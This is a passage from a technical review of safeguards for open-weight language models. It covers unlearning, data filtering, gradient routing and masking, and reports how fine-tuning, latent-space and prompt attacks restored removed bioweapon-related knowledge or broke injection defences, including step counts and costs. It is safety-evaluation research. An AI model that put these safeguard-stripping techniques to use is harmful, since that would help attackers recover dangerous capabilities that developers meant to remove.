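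In February 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on one model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using far shorter attacks of at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The attacks restored more than 30 percentage points on WMDP-Bio for every method that preserved the model's general ability. A single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

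| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After the best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 36% |

Before any attacks, circuit breaking had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness. Five standard prompt attacks raised its score only slightly, to 28%, so someone who tested it only with those prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone.

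TAR is the exception in the table, but it left models struggling with basic fluency. Che and colleagues' TAR models scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model. TAR resisted their brief fine-tuning but failed against the attacks by Qi and colleagues, which were about sixty times longer, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### What later tests found

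Developers have proposed better training recipes since the 2024 results. In February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues published the broadest follow-up, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including five models whose developers had already hardened them with circuit breaking, LAT, TAR or related methods. They searched through 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. This threshold excludes attacks that make a model compliant but destroy its general knowledge.

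All 21 models failed, each with a worst result above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines willingness to answer with how specific and convincing the answer is. The undefended version of the hardened models reached 0.88, and a successor to circuit breaking reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the model's score on the knowledge test had already fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

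Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defences themselves on three models, in case the released versions were unrepresentative. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material, so their result does not cover data filtering, alone or combined with circuit breaking.

Fine-tuning may not even be the easiest way to get past these safeguards. Without any fine-tuning, Kuo, Smith and Yadav raised attack success on models protected by TAR and by a newer method, SEAM, from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96% (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, May 2026). TAR again held up better than SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate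 its prompts and activations more easily than they can fine-tune it.

### How long each claim lasted

| Defence | Claimed | Broken | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | March 2024 | September 2024 | Knowledge hidden but still present |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024 | Knowledge hidden, and too few attack runs in the original test |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | Knowledge hidden, and too few attack runs in the original test |
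| Circuit breaking | 2024 | February 2025 by tampering, October 2025 by prompts | Knowledge hidden, and training on a limited stock of attacks |
| LAT | 2024 | February 2025 | Knowledge hidden but still present |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 2024 | October 2025 | Original tests used fixed or weak attacks |
| StruQ | February 2024 | October 2025 | Trained on known attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | Trained on known attacks |
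| Injection detectors | 2024 and 2025 | March and October 2025 | Trained on known attacks |
| Data Sentinel, MELON | 2025 | October 2025 | Original tests used weak attackers |

How long a safeguard lasted partly reflects how soon someone competent tried to break it. StruQ lasted twenty months and MetaSecAlign three, but the same team broke both in the same study, so the difference does not show that StruQ was sturdier.

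### What can be said for the defences

Some of these breaks fell outside what the defenders had promised to prevent. RMU's developers assumed an attacker who could only send prompts, and they reported that fine-tuning could disable RMU, which is a fair answer to the ten-example result. It is a weaker answer to another finding by Łucki and colleagues, who used the model's weights to find text that raised RMU's score to 53.9% when placed before a question. In earlier tests, prompts of this kind had reportedly not worked.

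TAR's developers had also disclosed weaknesses in its resistance, which varied under less compute-intensive forms of fine-tuning that alter only a small set of added weights, and under some training speeds they had not simulated. Qi and colleagues agree that the TAR paper contained this result, but say that its security claims did not emphasise it. The developers released a second version of the model, which fixed the problem with the chat format but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. They also reduced their claim from thousands of steps to "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning" in the abstract of the version of the paper published in 2025.

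A more general reply is that an imperfect defence still makes attacks harder. Qi and colleagues accept that this may be true in some cases, and compare it to the way testers certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. TAR would deserve a similar rating, because attackers needed hundreds of steps or more to break it, whereas they needed only ten examples to break RMU. But 1,000 steps on a model this small is little work for anyone who fine-tunes models regularly.

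The best evidence that defences make attackers do more work comes from a test in which Hossain and colleagues limited their attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful training data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this weaker attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though it fell only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned still allowed scores of at least 0.82. A developer might reasonably use such a defence to stop customers from removing safeguards by accident, but it would not stop deliberate removal.

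Nasr and colleagues also concede that detectors are easy to install and block unsophisticated attackers. For open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

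## Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data

Unlearning failed on open-weight models mainly because the knowledge was still in the weights. A developer can try to avoid this by leaving documents about a dangerous topic out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. By mid-2025 several large companies had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. O'Brien and colleagues published a much more open test in August 2025. They trained models from scratch with and without filtering, attacked both kinds, and released the weights so that others could attack them too.

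### How the filter works

A filter for pretraining data must process hundreds of millions of documents, so it needs a way to clear most of them with little compute. O'Brien and colleagues start with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model picked these out of 15,231 scientific papers on biology related to bioweapons, and the team dropped any term that was too common in ordinary biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.

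The rest can go to a small classifier, which estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted material. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled ones were scientific papers. Because the same knowledge appears on the web in other forms, the team used a language model to rewrite many of these documents as lectures, exams and articles. Building and running both stages adds an estimated 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model.

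The strongest version of the filter leaves out the classifier and discards every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. A weaker version uses the classifier to readmit some documents late in pretraining, when the model trains on a higher proportion of scientific text.

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so less training does not explain differences between them. One training run took about five days on 128 specialised chips, and a $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs.

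### What the filtered models knew

Scores on WMDP-Bio partly reflect skill at guessing, so the team also used two stricter versions of the benchmark. One is a multiple-choice test of 868 questions, which excludes the 405 that other models could guess from the answer choices. The other is a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongest filter | Guessing |
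|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP-Bio questions | 53% | 40% | 25% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73% | 49% | 25% |
| The other 868 questions | 43% | 35% | 25% |
| Cloze test | 36% | 24% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% | varies |

The filtered model fell to chance on the cloze test but stayed ten points above chance on the cleaned multiple-choice test. Either some knowledge got past the filter, or test-taking skill can still raise scores on the cleaned test. O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the filter had removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology. They added nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents to the training data of a filtered model and the unfiltered one, and both scores rose by only about two points.

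Circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful requests, did about as well as filtering at this stage, scoring slightly better on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the cloze test. A developer who never tried fine-tuning the models would have had little reason to prefer either method.

### What fine-tuning restored

In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. They ran it for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over three times as many steps as any earlier study in their comparison. The filtered models held up better than models that used circuit breaking, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training. The researchers report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning.

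The two methods differed more clearly when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Fine-tuning on harmless text had similarly undone RMU.

Filtering held up less well against a latent-space attack, in which someone who has the weights leaves them unchanged but alters the model's activations while it runs. The team tuned such an alteration on 32 practice questions, and it worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test, though not on the cloze test. They speculate that the model had learned a general trick for multiple-choice questions. This is plausible, since recovered knowledge should have helped on both tests, but it is also a convenient explanation, and the cloze test may just be harder. The filtered models also did worse than circuit-broken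 ones when a prompt included sample questions and answers.

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a very large amount. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, roughly 1/460 of the chip time needed to train the model. At rental prices of a few dollars per chip-hour, it would cost around a hundred dollars. An attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 10,000 or more. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model resists a given amount of fine-tuning, but it is not evidence that the model would resist unlimited fine-tuning.

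The researchers think an attacker would find it harder to get the right data than enough computing power. Making the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, so they suggest that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. I would give that estimate less weight for the proxy material, because the papers came from PubMed, which is public, and the main difficulty is knowing which ones to choose. Actually dangerous material may be much harder to collect.

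### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore than hidden knowledge

The usual explanation is that a model trained on filtered data never learned the dangerous material, so an attacker has to supply the facts instead of just uncovering a hidden capability. This explanation predicts the Wikipedia result.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false information. They thought this might protect it more than leaving the information out, because an attacker would have to undo the false beliefs before teaching the truth. They had a language model rewrite the papers on dangerous topics in two ways, one with subtle errors that a layperson would miss and one with the content replaced by garbled school biology. They then added these documents to the last stage of pretraining.

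Training on the false documents didn't work. They slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but on the other tests they were more likely to raise the filtered model's score than to lower it. Since false statements can't teach true ones, something else must have caused the gain. The team suspects that the documents made the model familiar with the vocabulary of biology, which helps with guessing. It also suspects that the errors, invented separately for each document, were too inconsistent to form a coherent false belief.

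Filtering still seems to protect a model through the absence of the dangerous material, not through anything put in its place. But the model learns a good deal of related biology in pretraining, which may help it learn the missing material quickly.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing all information about the excluded documents from a model's weights does not guarantee slow relearning. They measure this information as mutual information, which is how much the weights reveal about the excluded documents. It is zero if the filter is perfect and the excluded documents are drawn independently of the rest. In one counterexample, which nobody would produce by filtering, a model's outputs contain no information about the right answers, yet a single training step restores them because everything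 needed to compute them is intact just beneath the final layer.

### An independent attack on the released models

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues also attacked the released models. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, much as 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 both make 24, but fine-tuning changes some of these sets faster than others. Their attack, which requires access to the weights, switches the model to a faster set in one quick pass, without any data or training, and then fine-tunes it as usual.

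The table gives average accuracy on WMDP-Bio after 293 training updates, over three runs.

| Model | On material used in the attack | On held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strongest filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strongest filter, weights rewritten first | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues also rewrote the unfiltered model's weights to make it learn more slowly. The rewritten model then did slightly worse on held-out material than the filtered model, whose weights they had not changed. They conclude that the tamper resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

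That claim goes further than the paper's results. A model can raise its score on the training material by memorising it, so the score on held-out material matters more, and the filtered model remained six points behind on that measure. The gap is uncertain because the filtered model's score varied by about five points between runs. The comparison is also uneven because only the filtered model was accelerated. Slowing down an unfiltered model does not protect it, because an attacker can rewrite the weights again.

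The attack nevertheless makes the 10,000-step figure less reliable. A preparation that takes almost no compute cut the filtered model's held-out disadvantage from about 15 points to 6 in fewer than 300 updates, and a longer run might eliminate it.

In O'Brien and colleagues' test, the released filtered models narrowly withstood fine-tuning on a small budget, in that fine-tuning alone did not bring them level with the unfiltered model on unseen questions. Every version tested failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt.

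### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A document can be harmless except for a few sentences. Discarding it wastes good text, but keeping it lets the model learn from those sentences. Language models can learn from a surprisingly small amount of text on a subject. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. One version of their method leaves the unwanted tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a blank marker. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so Rathi and Radford instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

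They measured how much this reduced the models' medical ability by comparing their loss on medical text, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next. With blanked tokens, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering also reduced ability in biology less.

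Token filtering improved refusal training, which was unexpected because recognising medical questions might seem to require understanding medicine. After training to refuse these questions, the model with blanked tokens did so twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

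Document filtering did less well against fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with blanked tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples had largely reversed in an earlier test. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

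In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found much the same in November with models of up to a billion weights. They also tried active suppression, in which every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had filtered out. The table shows their largest models. The two middle columns give the rise in loss on exam questions compared with an unfiltered model, which for a good safeguard should be large for medicine and small for biology.

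| Safeguard | Medicine | Biology | Medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the resources needed for the attack by about 20. Its advantage grew with model size and was only threefold in the smallest model tested. It is odd that suppression worked when false documents failed, since both methods do more than leave the model ignorant. One possible reason is that suppression directly reduces the model's ability to predict medical text, while false documents give it more practice with the vocabulary.

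The figure for document filtering alone, a hundred thousand tokens, is surprisingly small. It is about the length of a short book, and roughly 3,000 times less than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The two results are compatible because they use different criteria for recovery. A model's loss on medical papers probably falls as soon as it picks up their style and vocabulary, well before it can answer hard questions about them. The unfiltered model also had only a billion weights and had not learned much medicine, so the filtered one had less to catch up on. Anyone who quotes a number of steps or tokens that filtering can withstand should also say what the attacker was trying to recover.

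### What developers have tested on their own models

Anthropic published its own experiments in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report a 33% reduction in harmful capability, which sounds large, but accuracy on WMDP questions fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. The percentage counts only the part of the score above guessing:

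(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The same formula gives about 46% for O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter on the full WMDP-Bio test. This is only a rough comparison because the models and questions differ.

A developer can't judge a filter by its accuracy on labelled examples alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data as well. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on examples that language models had written. The best was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the data, so they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier. The model they then trained did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect this happened because the artificial examples did not resemble real web pages.

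Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work. Against someone who has the weights, their filter counts as not yet tested.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model by any reasonable kind of fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the attacker. They rewarded the model for success at tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

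The resulting model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below "High", a level in OpenAI's risk framework that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

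This is a better test than a quiz in some respects, because the attackers had OpenAI's own training tools and the threshold was a level of capability that the company considers dangerous. In the test, gpt-oss stayed below that threshold. But OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release. It also compared gpt-oss with other models rather than with an otherwise identical one trained on different data, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of pretraining data contributed. The attack used methods from mid-2025, and later ones may be stronger.

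### What filtering costs legitimate biology

Scores on O'Brien and colleagues' general tests barely changed after filtering, but those tests mostly cover subjects other than the filtered one. Their blocklist is deliberately crude and includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which appear in much ordinary medical writing. In one check that included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged contained the unwanted material. When the team added a classifier and discarded only flagged documents that it rated more likely harmful than not, the share of pretraining documents removed fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. By the classifier's ratings, nearly nine-tenths of the documents removed by the strongest filter, the blocklist alone, were probably harmless.

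Other teams measured the damage to neighbouring subjects directly. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its harm in chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised loss on biology questions about a third as much as on medical questions. Suppression, the stronger safeguard, was also more selective, raising loss on biology questions about a seventh as much as on medical questions.

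A company with a closed model can reduce how much filtering hurts legitimate users. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered version and giving trusted users a fully capable one. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so the company could teach the missing material to a copy of the filtered model without starting again. A developer that releases open weights can't separate users this way. A virologist who wants the missing knowledge has to fine-tune the model, and anything that makes this easier also helps an attacker.

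### Harms that filtering does not reach

Filtering seems to work on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It works much less well on behaviour. A model can insult someone without having read abusive text, and researchers had found in earlier studies that removing toxic text could make models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from one of those studies. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into misbehaving, and it was considerably easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but doesn't need to know how to culture a pathogen to refuse to explain it.

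Hacking requires precise knowledge, but it is hard to filter out because defenders need nearly all of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity among the capabilities that may be too intertwined for filtering to separate. A developer could hardly remove everything about software vulnerabilities and still sell a good programming assistant.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. This matters more as models do more of their own research. The added risk is limited, since someone who can find the right paper could have read it without the model, but the model may still be able to explain the paper to a person who couldn't follow it.

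### Whether the result carries over to larger models

The direct evidence comes from rather weak models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53% on the WMDP-Bio questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a similarly sized Meta model, scored 72%. The researchers stopped training their unfiltered model once it had passed 50% and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments.

Rathi and Radford's experiments showed some encouraging trends. Filtering set larger models back more than smaller ones. Larger models could also compensate for a crude filter, because they learned more from the harmless text that remained.

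The fine-tuning trends are worse. Rathi and Radford found that, with every safeguard they used, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi found that document filtering withstood about 130,000 tokens of medical text in their smallest model and 100,000 in their largest, even though the largest had nine times as many weights.

Filtering mistakes may also matter more in larger models. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. They warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, in which case filtering would become more effective as models grow up to a point and then less effective. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could work out dangerous knowledge from individually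 harmless documents. A filter that judges documents one at a time would not remove them.

To settle the question, someone would have to train a large model twice, with and without the dangerous material, and let outsiders attack both versions. The two released models that Rosati and colleagues attacked have 6.9 billion weights each. Judging by its name, gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many, but there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

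## Confining or distilling away knowledge so that it does not return

A developer who filters pretraining data has to find nearly all of the dangerous documents before training begins, and retrain the model if the filter works poorly. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this. One is to train the model on the documents but confine what it learns from them to a small set of weights, which the developer then deletes. The other is to suppress the knowledge in a finished model with ordinary unlearning, then train a new model to imitate the result. Both are meant to produce a model that, like a filtered one, lacks the knowledge rather than hiding it.

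### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples undid most of RMU's unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better method would last. To create the best possible case of unlearning, they trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to the oracle's on both English and Korean text.

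The bilingual model now behaved as if it had never learned Korean, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle. They also trained a model with random weights to match the oracle in the same way, and it learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The two imitators had behaved alike, so the difference in speed must come from what was already in their weights when the imitation began. Fine-tuning had changed how the bilingual model used its knowledge of Korean but had not removed that knowledge.

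A test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. Fine-tuning the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. An attacker who had the original model would not need to do this, but the test helps diagnose where the knowledge went.

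There are at least two explanations for why so little retraining is needed. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, one standard unlearning method leaves the model's weights in a state where small changes can reverse the unlearning. The other explanation is that unlearning suppresses more than the targeted facts. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report, making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. If unlearning facts about pathogens also suppresses harmless biology, retraining on harmless biology may bring both back. That would explain why the ten examples didn't need to mention anything dangerous.

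### Relearning curves and the filtered yardstick

Researchers measure durability with a relearning attack. They fine-tune the model on the forgotten material, material it was supposed to keep, or a mixture, and plot its score against the number of fine-tuning steps. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a model whose general ability has collapsed does not count as robust, however little it relearns.

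Every relearning curve rises eventually, because any working model can learn new material. A useful baseline is therefore a model of the same design trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. If the safeguarded model relearns the knowledge no faster than the baseline learns it, the attacker gains nothing from the earlier training of the safeguarded model or the model it came from.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scored 70% on a four-choice test before unlearning and 25% afterwards, and that fine-tuning could eventually take it to 80%. If each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, the score after k steps is

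A(k) = 80 − 55e^(−k/τ)

where a larger τ means slower relearning. The score returns to 70% when k = τ ln(55/10), or about 1.7τ. The table sets τ at 30 for the unlearned model, 180 for the distilled one and 200 for the filtered one. All the figures are illustrative.

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned | Unlearned, then distilled | Retrained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
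| 40 | 66% | 36% | 35% |
| 100 | 78% | 48% | 47% |
| 200 | 80% | 62% | 60% |
| Steps to regain 70% | 51 | 307 | 341 |

In this example, none of the three models has regained its old score after 40 steps, but all three have by 500, so the result depends on when the tester stops. The comparison between the models depends less on that choice. The distilled model takes 90% as many steps as the filtered one to regain its score, and the unlearned model takes 15%.

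### Steering what a model learns into known weights

The first method depends on a detail of how training works. After a model predicts a piece of text, the training algorithm works backwards from the error through the network and calculates a gradient for each unit, which is how much a change in that unit's output would change the error. It then uses these gradients to adjust the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking or weakening this backward signal along chosen paths, depending on what the text is about. In simplified notation, the gradient at a unit v becomes

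g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every unit u that v feeds into, and ∂u/∂v is how much u changes with v. The developer chooses the number α for each path and each piece of text. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0, no learning signal passes along that path. The model still uses the whole network to make predictions, and the mask affects only which weights are updated.

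Cloud and colleagues turned this into a way to remove knowledge. They add extra units to a model, direct what it learns from the unwanted text into those units, and delete the units after training. Brief fine-tuning on acceptable text then repairs the damage from the deletion.

The method is attractive because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment, they trained a model with 303 million weights and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to one position in its internal activations. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had targeted only "California". They suggest that once part of a model has learned a topic, it also helps predict related text that nobody labelled. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the topic.

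If that is right, routing should work even when a developer misses many of the dangerous documents. They tested this on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, both before and after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, roughly in proportion to the amount of text routed.

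With every forest story labelled, filtering was the most durable method. Under the same condition, and after a correction for the general damage it did, the original version of routing withstood fine-tuning only about as well as RMU, which outside researchers broke.

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing on a model with 0.7 billion weights, using 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the region initially hurt the model's performance on ordinary web text more than on papers about dangerous biology. After the repair, they retrained the model on two of those papers. Its loss on similar papers stayed 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. This is evidence that routing had localized some of the knowledge, but most real attackers would retrain on more than two documents.

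### Selective gradient masking

Blocking the gradient partway through the network also distorts what every earlier layer learns, because those layers depend on it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called selective gradient masking, which calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted updates.

The developer first reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted topic. The main experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. It reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer (the components that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. How the model processes each document then depends on the document's label.

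| Document | Part of the model that makes the prediction | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All of it | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the reserved part | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All of it | Both |

The second kind of document trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved part. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes the knowledge stored in them. In the Wikipedia experiment, only a tenth of the non-biology articles were used this way, and the rest were treated as unlabelled.

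A biology article that the classifier misses is also treated as unlabelled, so it can update any weight. If a filter misses such an article, the model learns from it as usual. With masking, by the time the model trains on a missed article, the reserved weights are already good at biology and do much of the predicting. Shilov and colleagues checked this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. With every mask switched off, Spanish text still produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text did.

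They then measured how much knowledge escaped. They left a fifth of the Spanish stories unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, and deleted the reserved weights after training. The remaining model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, whereas the equivalent figure for a filter is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging because filtering mistakes may matter more in larger models. But Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English, and the researchers chose at random which stories to leave unlabelled. A real classifier would tend to miss the documents that look least like the rest, and those may be the ones the reserved weights are worst at absorbing.

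### How masking compares with filtering

The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, and its label errors came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They expressed each loss of ability in terms of training compute, so a loss of 38%, for example, means that an unfiltered model could have done as well with 38% less compute.

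| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology lost | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Neighbouring sciences lost | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge lost | Gained 10% | Gained 15% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning steps to regain biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the freed training time on other articles. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less damage to medicine and chemistry, but it slowed learning everywhere else. The paper's introduction gives the slowdown as 6%, not 5%. For a leading model, a slowdown of that size would cost a large sum of money.

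RMU, applied to an unfiltered copy, lasted 50 steps. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology, so the attacker needed 13 million tokens to defeat RMU and about 92 million to defeat masking. By my arithmetic, the whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Defeating masking therefore took roughly two-thirds as much text as the developer had tried to remove, which looks more like teaching the model the subject again than uncovering knowledge it still had.

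Part of masking's durability could come from general damage, since a model that is worse at everything also relearns more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model resisted relearning for about as long as the weakly filtered one. Its biology knowledge recovered faster at first, but the weakly filtered model later caught up. The researchers infer that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

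An attacker who has the weights can break selective gradient masking with 350 training steps on 92 million tokens of relevant text. That is 3.6% of the 9,689 steps that trained the model. The comparison with filtering is more favourable to the method, but it rests on one fine-tuning recipe that the method's developers ran. They also measured only loss, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

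### Larger models with removable parts

Until the developer deletes the reserved weights, a masked model could serve as the fuller version that Rathi and Radford suggested giving to trusted users. The main Wikipedia model would have served this purpose poorly, because even before deletion it knew only as much biology as an unfiltered model with 85% less training. When Shilov and colleagues relaxed the masks, this shortfall fell to 30%, and deletion still caused a loss of 88%.

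Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed this idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. An 800-million-weight model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and switching on several at once did not make it worse. They report better trade-offs than filtering, unlearning, or fine-tuning a separate copy of a filtered model for each subject.

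GRAM has 5 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the Wikipedia model and approaching the 6.9 billion of the largest public filtering experiment. It is not an independent replication, because its authors include Alex Cloud, who led the original work on gradient routing, and contributors to the papers on masking and distillation.

All of these methods require the developer to decide before training which subjects to isolate. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) may avoid this by sorting the training data into clusters by meaning and assigning the clusters to separate blocks of weights, so nobody has to identify the dangerous ones in advance. That could make it easier to remove a subject that nobody had worried about before training, although the summary emphasises preserving general performance rather than resisting attackers.

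### Copying a model's behaviour without its hidden knowledge

A developer can't route the gradients of a model that has already been trained, but Lee and colleagues' second finding suggests another option. Their random-weight model had learned to behave like the oracle and was just as slow to learn Korean. They asked whether a copy would also be slow to learn Korean if the model it copied knew the language and had only been trained to suppress it.

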